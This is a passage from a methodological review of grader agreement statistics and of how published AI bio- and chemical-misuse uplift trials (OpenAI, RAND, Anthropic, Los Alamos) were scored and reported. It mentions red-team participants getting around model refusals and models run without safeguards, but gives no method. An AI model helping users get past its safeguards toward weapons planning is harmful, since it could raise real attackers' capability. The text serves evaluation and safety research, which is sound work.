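Blinding stops graders from scoring a plan according to which arm it came from, but two blinded graders can still give the same plan a 4 and a 7. One may focus on a missing step and the other on how well the remaining steps fit together. To find out how common this is, researchers have at least two graders score the same plans independently. Inter-rater reliability is the extent to which their scores agree beyond what chance would produce.

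### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percentage agreement is the share of plans on which two graders reach the same verdict. Suppose two graders pass or fail each of the 100 plans in the invented trial:

| | Grader B passes | Grader B fails |
|---|---|---|
| Grader A passes | 10 | 5 |
| Grader A fails | 5 | 80 |

They agree on 90 of the 100 plans, which sounds excellent. But each grader fails 85% of the plans, so they would often agree even if they handed out their verdicts at random. Both would pass a plan 0.15 × 0.15 of the time and fail it 0.85 × 0.85 of the time, for a total of 74.5%. Cohen's kappa shows how much of the remaining 25.5% the graders achieved:

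kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.61

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it is 0.61, much lower than the 90% rate of agreement, because the graders agree mainly about the failures. Of the 20 plans that at least one grader passed, both passed only ten.

If two graders agreed on 90 of 100 plans, kappa would be 0.80 if they agreed on 45 passes and 45 fails, but slightly below zero if all 90 agreements were fails. Misuse studies can easily end up near the second case, because few novices write a plan that would work. Graders in such a study could reach 90% agreement without agreeing on which plans are dangerous.

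### Measures for scores on a scale

Cohen's kappa treats every disagreement alike, so scores of 6 and 7 count as much as scores of 2 and 9. Weighted kappa counts larger gaps more heavily. The gap between 2 and 9 counts seven times as much as the gap between 6 and 7 with linear weights, and 49 times as much with quadratic weights. The choice can change the result noticeably, so researchers should report which weights they used.

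The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the plans, as opposed to differences between graders or plain inconsistency:

ICC = variance between plans / total variance

Scores in the invented trial have a standard deviation of 2, so their variance is 4. If 2.4 of that comes from the plans and 1.6 from the grading, the ICC is 0.6.

Some versions of the ICC measure consistency between graders, and others measure absolute agreement. If grader B always gives exactly one point less than grader A, the ICC for consistency is 1, because both graders rank the plans in the same order with the same gaps, but the ICC for absolute agreement is lower. Absolute agreement matters when plans have to reach a pass mark, or when different graders score different plans.

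Researchers can also use the ICC to compare graders with themselves. In *Evaluating ChatGPT's recommendations for systematic treatment decisions*, six experts judged ChatGPT-4's advice on treating head and neck cancer. The ICC between experts was 0.73 to 0.81, depending on the quality they were judging. Each expert also scored the same material twice, and the median ICC between the two rounds was 0.95. The experts may have remembered some of their earlier scores, but most of the disagreement between them seems to have come from consistent differences in their standards.

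Krippendorff's alpha is the most flexible of these measures. It compares the disagreement that researchers observe with the disagreement they would expect by chance:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

It works for any number of graders, for verdicts or scores, and when some scores are missing, for instance because five graders each read only 40 of the 100 plans. It also gives about 0.61 for the pass-or-fail example.

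| Measure | When it fits |
|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | As a supplement to the others, since it ignores chance |
| Cohen's kappa | Two graders, verdicts such as pass or fail |
| Weighted kappa | Two graders, a short ordered scale |
| Intraclass correlation | Two or more graders, numerical scores |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of graders, any type of score, gaps in the data |

Any measure of agreement that corrects for chance can be misleadingly low when the scores hardly vary. In *Harnessing ChatGPT and GPT-4 for evaluating the rheumatology questions*, six evaluators scored the reasoning behind two models' answers to medical exam questions. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.624 for the older ChatGPT but only 0.225 for GPT-4. It was lower for GPT-4 because nearly all of that model's answers scored close to the top of the scale, so small differences of opinion made up most of the variation.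 Gwet's AC2, which estimates chance agreement in a way that is less sensitive to lopsided scores, was 0.924 for GPT-4.

Both numbers are correct. The evaluators rarely disagreed by much, but their scores didn't reliably distinguish GPT-4's better answers from its worse ones. An uplift trial in which nearly every plan scores a 2 would have the same problem, so it helps to publish the coefficient together with how often graders gave each score.

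### What unreliable scoring costs

Random grading error doesn't change the average gap between the arms in points, because generous and harsh mistakes cancel out over many plans. It does spread the scores out, which makes a given gap harder to tell from luck. When researchers express the effect in standard deviations, it therefore looks smaller:

observed effect = true effect × √reliability

With a reliability of 0.6, a true effect of 0.5 standard deviations appears as 0.5 × √0.6, or about 0.39. A trial with perfect scoring needs about 64 people per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the true effect (80% power). Imperfect scoring requires dividing that number by the reliability, so this trial needs 64/0.6, or about 107 people per arm.

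It may be cheaper to hire another grader than 43 more people per arm. If each grader has reliability r and their errors are independent, the average of k graders has a reliability of

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Two graders with a reliability of 0.6 each give 1.2/1.6 = 0.75.

| Graders per plan | Reliability of the average | Observed effect | People needed per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 107 |
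| 2 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 85 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 78 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 75 |

Adding a second grader reduces the number of people needed per arm by 22, while adding a fourth reduces it by only about three. In the invented trial, with 50 people per arm, a second grader would reduce the standard error from 0.40 to 0.36 points. Even an unlimited number of graders couldn't reduce it below 0.31, because the novices differ in skill.

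Random error does more damage when graders only pass or fail each plan. Suppose 30% of the AI arm's plans and 20% of the control arm's deserve to pass, and graders wrongly fail 10% of the good plans and wrongly pass 10% of the bad ones. They will pass 34% of the AI arm's plans and 26% of the control arm's, so a true gain of ten percentage points shrinks to eight. Recruiting more participants doesn't fix this. In a misuse study, the smaller measured gain makes the AI look safer than it is.

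### Why graders can agree and still be wrong

High agreement shows that graders respond to the same features of a plan, but not that those are the right features. For example, two graders who both like the step-by-step lists common in AI-assisted texts would give such texts extra credit, and their scores would match.

A bias that graders share can even raise the measured reliability while making the trial's result less accurate. Suppose the two graders with an ICC of 0.6 both add a point to every plan written in a tidy chatbot style. If half of all plans have that style, regardless of their quality, the bonus adds 0.25 to the variance between plans and raises the ICC from 2.4/4, or 0.60, to 2.65/4.25, or 0.62. If the style appears in 70% of the AI arm's plans and 30% of the control arm's, the bonus also adds 0.4 points to the measured uplift.

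Averaging only removes errors that differ from one grader to the next, so adding graders with the same taste wouldn't help. It is more useful to recruit graders with different backgrounds and report the uplift separately for each one. If one grader finds an uplift of 1.5 points and another finds 0.5, they are probably rewarding different things, and an average of 1.0 would hide that. Researchers could also try out a sample of plans, where that is safe, and check whether the high-scoring ones work.

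### Why every grader should score both arms

Suppose grader A scores all 50 plans from the AI arm and grader B scores all 50 from the control arm. If B grades one point more harshly than A, the measured uplift is one point too high. Agreement statistics can't detect this because each plan has only one score.

If both graders score all 100 plans, the harsher grader lowers both arms' scores equally, which doesn't affect the difference between them. If that is too much work, each grader can score 25 randomly chosen plans from each arm, and both can score the same 20 or so additional plans so that the researchers can calculate agreement.

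Graders' standards also drift over time. Shuffling the plans spreads this drift evenly across the arms of one trial, but it doesn't help researchers compare trials. Suppose the AI arm averages 6.0 in one year's trial and 6.6 in the next, with a newer model. The newer model may be better, or the graders may have become more generous. Researchers can check by mixing some of the old plans, unmarked, into the new batch. If the old plans now score 0.4 points higher, only 0.2 of the 0.6-point increase could be due to the newer model.

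Two graders who discuss their work as they go may gradually shift their standards in the same direction. Their agreement would stay high, so researchers need to have them regrade earlier plans to notice the change.

### OpenAI's trial of January 2024

One of the first large uplift trials on biological misuse shows how much can depend on a single grader. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 100 participants, the largest of its kind at the time. Fifty were biology experts with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and fifty were students who had taken at least one university biology course. The researchers randomized each group separately, so 25 experts and 25 students had GPT-4 and the internet, and the rest had only the internet.

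The experts with AI used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions without refusing. The students used the standard version and spent some time trying to get around its refusals. Everyone did five written tasks in random order, in a supervised session of up to five hours. The tasks covered different stages of creating a biological threat, and each involved a different process and agent so that nobody would learn how to complete a whole project.

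OpenAI measured how long participants took on each task and asked them how difficult it was. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote a detailed rubric for each task, based on what an ideal answer would contain. One of its experts, who had a virology PhD and more than ten years of experience, scored the answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation. A second outside expert confirmed the scores, and an AI model checked them again. The human graders weren't told whether a participant had used GPT-4.

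| Average gain with GPT-4, out of 10 | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

None of these gains was statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of comparisons, though OpenAI notes that a single test of total accuracy would have been significant without that adjustment. Innovation scores were low in both arms, and GPT-4 didn't clearly affect the time taken or how hard people found the tasks. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave at most a mild uplift, and that even the evidence for a mild uplift was inconclusive.

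That caution was justified, because with 25 people per arm, a simple comparison has 80% power only for effects of at least about 0.8 standard deviations. If the scores for a task had a reliability of 0.6, the true effect would have to be about one standard deviation for the same power. OpenAI also pointed out that statistical tests mainly guard against false alarms, but missing a real danger may be the more serious mistake here.

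OpenAI also cautioned that the gain in completeness scores could reflect what participants knew or just what they wrote down. Participants with GPT-4 wrote longer answers with more relevant details. But language models tend to include everything that might matter, while someone searching the web may find a detail, consider it important and still not record it. OpenAI called for further research to separate the two explanations. The graders' agreement couldn't settle this, because two experts can easily agree that an answer mentions a detail, whichever explanation is correct.

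### Whether confirmation counts as independent scoring

Confirming another expert's score is different from scoring the answer from scratch. A second expert who sees a 6 will probably ask whether 6 is reasonable, and may let it stand even if they would have given a 4. Confirmation catches slips, such as a missed paragraph, but it is less likely to correct the first expert's general harshness or taste.

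When a second expert only confirms the first's score, researchers don't have the two independent sets of scores needed to calculate a kappa, and OpenAI reports no agreement figure. If one expert's reliability were 0.6, averaging two independent scores would raise it to 0.75, while confirmation would probably give a reliability between the two. The model's check can't replace a second independent score, because AI graders may favour AI-written text.

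The rubric made an independent second score especially valuable. Participants who missed an early step got no accuracy points for later steps in the same section, because in practice the failure would have stopped them there. This is a sensible way to score a plan, but one debatable decision about an early step could lower a score by several points.

The trial applied the same expert's standards to both arms, so any general harshness cancelled out in the comparison, and the blinding was better than none. But readers can't tell how different the results would have been if another expert had set those standards.

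### RAND's red-team study

RAND took nearly the opposite approach, with few plans and many graders. For *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest asked teams of researchers to play the part of attackers, which is known as red-teaming. The main comparison involved 12 teams of three. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had a language model, a different one for each team. The models dated from the summer of 2023. Teams had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours of work per person, to write a plan.

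Eight experts graded the plans on a scale from 1 to 9, four for biological feasibility and four for operational feasibility. The researchers multiplied the two average scores and took the square root to get a viability score. This formula penalizes a plan with one weak half, because an attack fails if either half fails. A plan with a 3 for both gets a 3, but a plan with a 5 and a 1 gets only 2.2.

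The experts scored the plans using a version of the Delphi method. Each expert first scored the plans alone. At a two-day meeting, the expert who had given a plan its lowest score explained their score first, followed by the one who had given the highest, and then the rest added anything new. Everyone then submitted a final score.

The eight teams with a language model averaged 3.30 and the four without one averaged 3.52, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). Mouton and colleagues estimate that they could have detected a difference of about one point with this sample, but would have needed ten times as many teams to detect a difference of 0.22.

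Unlike confirmation, the Delphi method begins with independent scores, and researchers could calculate an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) from them. Mouton and colleagues report only that the experts were "initially in general agreement" on most plans and changed their scores modestly afterwards. The final scores are no longer independent. An expert may move towards the group because of a good argument, or because a senior colleague sounded certain. Many Delphi studies keep answers anonymous to prevent this kind of deference, but these experts met in person.

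The graders' group discussion lowered scores by more than half a point on average, over twice the measured difference between the arms. This doesn't bias the main comparison if both arms' scores fell equally, but it does undermine another finding. A team of people skilled at getting around AI safeguards, added late in the study, wrote the plan with the highest score of all 15, 5.24. Only four experts scored that plan, and they didn't discuss it as a group. The runner-up scored 5.11 after discussion. If the late team's plan had lost half a point, it would have come second.

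The study does not describe any blinding of the experts. Two of them worked at RAND and two at Gryphon Scientific, the organizations that supplied the team members, so some may have recognized a colleague's work or known who had access to a language model.

More graders would have improved precision only slightly. If a single expert's reliability were 0.6, the average of four experts' scores would already have a reliability of 0.86. The main weakness was that only one team per scenario worked without AI, so an unusually good or bad team could decide the comparison. Mouton and colleagues concluded that who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had a language model.

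### Medical trials that measured agreement

Two medical trials by one research group are examples of better reporting. In the first, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. For each case, all the physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely one, and proposed up to three next steps.

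The researchers had tested and revised the rubric on 65 pilot cases from 13 other people. In the trial, two blinded physicians scored each case independently and met to seek consensus only if their totals differed by more than 10%. Agreement between the graders, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.66. The researchers also reported a Cronbach's alpha of 0.64, which measures whether scores on different parts of the rubric tend to rise and fall together. It is easy to mistake for a second measure of agreement between graders.

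Physicians scored a median of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 percentage points (interval −4 to 8). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a later review, notes that this interval rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. The trial reported grader agreement of 0.66, which lets readers judge whether poor grading might explain the result. If 0.66 is roughly the reliability of one grader, two graders together reach about 0.80, so noisy scoring probably widened the interval only a little.

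In the second trial, 92 physicians answered harder questions about managing a patient's care, many of which had no single right answer. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports that graders agreed on 328 of 400 scored cases, with a pooled kappa of 0.80. Kappa ranged from 0.58 to 0.90 across the five cases.

This time GPT-4 did raise scores, by 6.5 percentage points (2.7 to 10.2). But graders gave credit for every reasonable answer and deducted nothing for wrong ones, and Goh and colleagues acknowledge that physicians with GPT-4 may have scored higher just because they wrote more. The diagnosis trial limited physicians to three diagnoses and three next steps, which made it harder to gain points by writing more, so the trial with the higher kappa may well have the more biased result.

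Some newer uplift trials depend less on agreement between graders because experts have less to judge. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, instruments produced most of the results. Deciding who had attended enough to be included in a secondary analysis required more judgement, and the researchers gave that decision to an independent three-person committee that didn't know the group assignments.

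Some tasks in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* asked participants to select every correct statement from a list. The researchers gave partial credit based on how many selections a participant would have to add or remove to match the answer key. Any two graders who apply this rule will get the same score. The drawback is that participants choose among statements someone else wrote instead of coming up with a plan.

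| Study | How experts scored the work | Agreement reported |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | One scored, a second confirmed, a model checked | None |
| Mouton and colleagues | Eight scored alone, met, then scored again | "General agreement", no coefficient |
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | Two scored each case independently | Weighted kappa 0.66 |
| Goh and colleagues, management | Two scored each case independently | 82% of cases, weighted kappa 0.80 |

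### How well AI graders agree with experts

Expert graders are expensive, so researchers would like AI models to do some of the grading. The evidence on whether they can is mixed, and much of it comes from older models. In *A Language Model–Powered Simulated Patient With Automated Feedback for History Taking*, GPT-4's judgments of which topics medical students had covered when questioning a simulated patient agreed closely with those of human raters (kappa 0.832).

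*The Validity of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Evaluating Medical Students* found almost no agreement between ChatGPT-4 and physicians on students' total scores in a practical exam (ICC 0.000, interval −0.072 to 0.203). ChatGPT-4 gave higher scores than the physicians in four of the six areas. Its median score for students' patient notes was 6 out of 6, compared with the physicians' 4. One likely reason for the contrast is that grading clinical reasoning takes judgement, while whether a student asked about allergies is close to a matter of fact.

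In the RAND study *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) had an AI grader score laboratory instructions written by 11 language models. Preliminary checks suggested that the AI grader scored them about as well as human experts using the same rubrics, but the researchers said they needed a more rigorous study to be sure.

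In a follow-up, *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) reused 48 AI-written biology answers from the earlier study. Three biologists with doctorates had scored each answer. The researchers treated the biologists' average as correct and measured how far other graders' scores were from it. GPT-4.1 was off by an average of 12% of the scale, or about one point on a scale from 1 to 10. Three research assistants without advanced training in biology were off by 19%, but after the researchers adjusted for differences between individual graders, the gap between the assistants and GPT-4.1 shrank to 1.5 percentage points and could have been due to chance.

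Accuracy depended heavily on the choice of model. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, was off by 26% with the same rubric. More elaborate instructions often made the grading worse, and giving the model the experts' rubric in one prompt usually worked best. Dev and colleagues estimate that this costs less than a thousandth as much as paying the research assistants.

Like 90% agreement, a low average error can be misleading when most answers deserve similar scores, because a grader who gives every answer the same score will rarely be far off. Something similar may have happened in another of the study's tests, in which AI agents attempted a computer-based biology task. Four models grading with one of the elaborate methods had exactly the same average error, 18.8%, as they would if they all gave every attempt the same score.

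These tests also don't compare how an AI grader scores AI-assisted and unassisted work, which is the comparison an uplift trial needs most. Dev and colleagues used four sets of material, each containing only human writing or only AI output. An AI grader could do well on all four and still be too generous to AI-assisted plans in a trial that mixes them with unassisted ones.

Researchers can test whether an AI grader is biased toward one arm by having experts score a random sample of plans from each arm and comparing the AI grader's error in the two arms. Suppose the AI grader scores plans 0.2 points higher than the experts do in the control arm and 0.7 points higher in the AI arm. It then adds 0.5 points to the uplift the experts would have found, even if it ranks the plans within each arm exactly as they do.

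## Which clinical-trial safeguards published uplift trials used

Medical researchers have turned most of the safeguards described so far into checklists that journals and regulators apply. No one requires uplift researchers to follow these checklists, and published uplift trials vary widely in how many of the safeguards they report.

### Medical standards

CONSORT 2025 lists 30 items that the report of a finished trial should contain, such as how researchers generated the random assignments, who was blinded and how many people dropped out of each arm. SPIRIT 2025 lists 34 items for the protocol, the plan that researchers write before a trial starts. A reader can compare the protocol with the report to check whether the researchers changed their main outcome.

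CONSORT-AI, from 2020, adds 14 items for trials of medical AI. According to Kelly and colleagues, these include the version of the algorithm, its updates and how people interact with it. They add that the medical frameworks assume a treatment that stays the same, whereas a chatbot's developer may update it during a trial.

ICH E9 is statistical guidance from the International Council for Harmonisation, which brings together drug regulators and drug companies. It describes a "blind review", in which statisticians inspect the data and settle any remaining questions about the analysis before they learn who was in which arm. Under a 2019 addendum, researchers should also define exactly which effect they want to estimate. In an uplift trial, they would have to decide in advance how to account for a control participant who secretly used a chatbot.

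Reviewers use Cochrane's risk-of-bias tool to judge how much the conduct of a trial could have distorted its result. It covers five areas: assignment, departures from the intended treatment, missing data, measurement of the outcome, and selective reporting. CONSORT is a reporting standard, so a trial in which nobody was blind can comply by saying so. Under Cochrane's tool, a trial is at high risk of bias if graders knew which arm they were scoring and this probably influenced their scores, even if the paper discloses it.

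### Standards written for AI trials

In May 2026, Kelly and colleagues published 33 guidelines, the most detailed attempt to adapt these rules to AI. Besides the advice on blinding and assignment described earlier, they ask researchers to set a minimum level of agreement between graders, such as an intraclass correlation above 0.70, and to hold calibration sessions. They also ask for a public registration with a date and web address, a completed CONSORT-AI or SPIRIT-AI checklist alongside the results, and a main analysis that keeps everyone in the arm they were assigned to. The blinding guideline doesn't include asking graders to guess the arm, so researchers could follow it and still not know whether writing style had revealed the arm to graders.

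Kelly and colleagues recommend treating a new claim about AI's effects as established only if p is below 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, because false alarms in a young field set bad precedents. This guideline could do harm in misuse studies, because missing a real effect on a dangerous task may be worse than a false alarm. If AI really adds half a standard deviation, a trial with 64 people per arm has an 80% chance of reaching p < 0.05 but only about a 51% chance of reaching p < 0.005.

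The stricter threshold also requires roughly 170 to 300 people per arm for a trial to have 80% power to detect effects of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, the range Kelly and colleagues suggest planning for. That is at least twice as many as Active Site had. They acknowledge that smaller teams may struggle to meet their requirements, and that nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research.

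*STREAM (ChemBio)* is mainly a standard for reporting benchmarks, with preliminary guidance on uplift studies in an appendix. Several of its questions also apply to trials. They cover who the graders were, how they worked and how closely they agreed. They also cover which results would have disproved the developer's conclusion, whether the developer registered these in advance, and how long staff had to interpret the results before release.

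### Anthropic's 2025 trial

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared seven AI companies and listed a human uplift trial for only one of them, Anthropic. Anthropic's trials therefore get more scrutiny here than those of companies that published none.

Anthropic described the trial in the system card for its Claude 4 models, a document released with the models that covers their abilities and risks. Groups of eight to ten people, recruited through two outside contractors, had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet access, and the other groups also had a Claude model without its safeguards. Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans with a detailed rubric.

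| Group | Average score | Ratio to control |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Every participant's plan contained critical failures. Anthropic had judged that an uplift ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk. It concluded that Opus 4 was too close to the limit to rule out the need for stronger safeguards, and it released the model with those safeguards.

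That was a reasonable reading of such a small trial. Anthropic doesn't explain what the ± figures mean. If they are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the 95% interval for Opus 4's ratio runs from about 1.8 to 3.6. If they are standard errors or confidence intervals, the interval is wider. The ratio is also very sensitive to the control group's average. If the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, Opus 4's ratio would have reached 2.8.

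Anthropic calls this a controlled trial but doesn't say whether it randomly chose who got Claude. If the contractors filled one group first, or if people who knew AI well ended up with the model, the groups could have differed from the start. Anthropic also doesn't say whether Deloitte's graders knew which group each plan came from, how many people graded each plan, or whether anyone dropped out. *STREAM (ChemBio)* uses this trial as an example of a valuable test that may be less useful if outsiders can't examine its methods.

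The missing agreement figure is a particular problem because Anthropic warned elsewhere in the same document that a set of 33 biology questions had "low scoring reliability due to human grading". Those questions had their own rubrics and outside expert graders, much like the uplift trial. However, when Deloitte updated the trial's rubric, Anthropic also reported an older model's uplift under the new version (1.53 for Claude Sonnet 3.7), so readers can compare the models on the same scale.

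Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes an earlier, even smaller laboratory pilot. In 2024, eight people tried basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic saw no sign of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, so there was little room for the AI to help.

### Anthropic's trials in 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) covers two trials with more highly trained participants. In one, 20 people with PhDs in molecular biology had up to 20 hours over three days to write reports on new biological methods. Anthropic's reporting is better than in 2025 in some ways. Several experts graded each report independently, and Anthropic says it "pre-registered" what would count as a worrying result: a significant difference between the groups and at least some participants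 fully succeeding. But it names no public registry, so outsiders can't check the date or the wording. It also gives no agreement figure for the graders and doesn't explain how participants were assigned, saying only that they "were split" into two groups.

The group with Claude scored about twice as high as the control group. The experts generally did not consider any plan highly creative or likely to succeed, so the result wasn't alarming by Anthropic's standard.

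In the other trial, PhD-level biologists wrote a detailed laboratory protocol for a difficult virology task. Deloitte's rubric included 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail. Anthropic repeated this trial in April for a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview.

| Model participants used | Average critical failures | Days allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 8.4 | 2 |
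| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.6 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.6 | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 4.3 | 3 |

Among the three Opus models, the more days a group had, the fewer failures it had, so extra time might explain why people did better with Opus 4.5 than with the newer Opus 4.6. Anthropic acknowledges this possibility, but later added that the groups with Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview all had 16 hours of working time, which makes the number of days less important. Time can't explain the gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, since both groups had three days.

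Chance or recruitment might explain part of the difference between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. The April comparison included 12 people with Mythos Preview, 10 with Opus 4.6 and 6 with only the internet. The Opus 4.6 group averaged 6.6 failures, the same as in February, so Anthropic probably reused the February results. If so, nobody randomized people between the two models, and a difference between the people recruited in winter and in spring would look like a difference between the models. Anthropic reports that people with Mythos Preview did significantly better than the control group, but doesn't say whether it randomized people between those two groups.

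This trial also shows why it matters when researchers set a threshold. In earlier rounds, Anthropic had registered an average below 4.5 critical failures as an important warning sign. In February, after further analysis and discussions with experts, it lowered the threshold to 1.8, which it considered more representative of the obstacles people meet when they carry out a protocol in a real laboratory. The change made no difference to Opus 4.6, whose average of 6.6 was above both thresholds. Two months later, Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, which was below the old threshold but well above the new one.

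Anthropic changed the threshold before it published the Mythos Preview result, and its reason is plausible, since a protocol with even one critical failure wouldn't work. A public, dated record of both thresholds would still have helped readers judge whether the company had already seen early results from the stronger model when it made the change.

Anthropic calls another exercise from April an uplift trial, but describes no control group. Ten biologists with Mythos Preview wrote plans for a catastrophic scenario, and outside experts judged that no plan was both "highly uplifted" and likely to succeed. Graders can't be blinded if they have to rate how much a model helped, because they must know, or assume, that the writer had one. Their rating also relies on a guess about what the writer would have produced alone, instead of a measured difference.

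In June 2026, Anthropic reported a chemistry trial for Claude Mythos 5 in which seven PhD chemists had the model and three had only the internet. Outside experts graded the work, and Anthropic concluded that the model provided significant uplift. Anthropic doesn't explain why the groups were so unequal or how the chemists were assigned to them. With a standard deviation of 2 points, as in the invented trial, groups of seven and three would give a standard error of about 1.4 points for the difference between their means.

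The evidence that worried Anthropic most in June came from an exercise with no control group. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against a crop disease. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist beat all three teams that had one, which Anthropic took as a sign that the model had cancelled out the difference in knowledge. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, but nobody did the work that way to check. METR's developers made similar guesses about how long their own tasks would have taken without AI.

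By September, the evaluations that Anthropic listed for Claude Mythos 5.1 included no trial with a control group. Anthropic repeated the crop exercise with five teams and found that graders couldn't reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists'. This resembles a blinding test, although it concerned expertise rather than AI access. Ratings varied widely in a separate exercise in which experts tried to misuse the model. Two chemists rated its help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and a third gave it zero.

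### The Los Alamos study and the case for description

Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* that uplift studies shouldn't aim for a statistical test. In their pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, ten employees without laboratory experience attempted a routine three-day procedure with harmless bacteria. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. Everyone could try twice, and an instrument checked the final sample for the intended protein.

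The researchers say they divided the participants randomly, but not how. They describe no concealment, blinding or preregistration. They do publish a result for every person and every day, which lets readers count successes in several ways:

| What counts as success | With ChatGPT | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished all three days on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
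| Instrument confirmed the protein | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The methods section defines success as detection of the protein, which gives a difference of one person between the groups. The text emphasizes how many people finished, which gives a difference of two on the first attempt. None of these differences is close to significant, because with five people per group, a standard exact test requires a difference of at least four. Preregistering a main outcome would have made it clear which result to rely on.

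Experts also helped participants who got stuck, for example by suggesting another prompt, and gave brief guidance before a second attempt. These experts could see who had ChatGPT. If the internet group got stuck more often, it would have received more help, making the uplift look smaller. Romero-Severson and colleagues accept that this help makes the control group's success rate unreliable.

They argue that formal tests don't make sense because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and success is too hard to measure. They would rather record every mistake at every step, and give observations of how people use the AI as much weight as the scores. For instance, in early sessions with a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, the model often told people to press a red button on equipment that had none. Participants who used o1 complained that its answers were too long and slowed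 them down. A success rate would not have revealed either problem, and both suggest ways to make a model less useful to an attacker or more useful to a student.

This is a good argument for collecting detailed observations but a weak one against randomized comparisons, because differences between people are the reason to randomize. Those differences make a larger, more expensive trial necessary, but they also make it harder to infer cause from watching five people. Romero-Severson and colleagues add that regulators don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer. But Anthropic uses its trials to help decide which safeguards a model needs, and that decision depends on the size of the effect.

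Their rule for choosing a sample size has a similar weakness. If a determined attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, the rule calls for about 100 people in the AI group, to catch a success that happens 1% of the time. With 100 people, the chance of seeing at least one such success is only 63%, and raising it to 95% would take about 300 people. Without a control group, nobody could tell whether the AI had caused the success.

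They also suggest making tasks harder by adding obstacles, such as mislabelled samples, that people without AI would struggle to diagnose. If researchers choose obstacles because they expect AI to help with them, the trial will show more uplift than a typical task would. Their advice to have several observers take notes independently is sounder, because researchers can then compare the observers' descriptions, just as double scoring lets them compare grades.

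### Trials compared

The tables show which safeguards the main trials report. "Partly" means the researchers did or described only some of what the safeguard requires. A dash means the safeguard wasn't assessed here or doesn't apply, for instance because a clock or an instrument measured the outcome.

| Trial | Randomization method | Concealment | Blinded graders | Blinding test | Double scoring with agreement |
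|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues (RAND), 2024 | — | — | Not reported | Not reported | Partly |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Partly | Not reported | Reported | Not reported | Not done |
| METR, 2025 | Reported | Reported | — | — | — |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues, 2025 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | — | — |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
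| Anthropic, 2026 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Partly |
| Scale AI and SecureBio, 2026 | Partly | Not done for ten people | — | — | — |
| Hong and colleagues (Active Site), 2026 | Reported | Reported | Reported | — | — |

| Trial | Preregistration | Plan fixed before unblinding | Everyone analysed | Contamination check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues (RAND), 2024 | — | — | Reported | — |
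| OpenAI, 2024 | Not reported | Not reported | — | Supervised sessions |
| METR, 2025 | — | — | Partly | Reported |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues, 2025 | Not reported | Not reported | Reported | Not reported |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Partly | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Scale AI and SecureBio, 2026 | — | — | — | Partly |
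| Hong and colleagues (Active Site), 2026 | Reported | Reported | Reported | Reported |

A team may have used a safeguard that is "not reported", so some trials may have been better than their reports, as in the medical studies of concealment. For example, Anthropic may well have assigned people at random and sent Deloitte unlabelled plans.

Blinding matters most in the trials where experts graded written plans, but these trials report the fewest safeguards. OpenAI is the only one of the three organizations that reports blinding its graders, and none reports asking graders to guess which arm each plan came from. So c − f, the difference between arms in how often graders suspected AI, is unknown for these trials.

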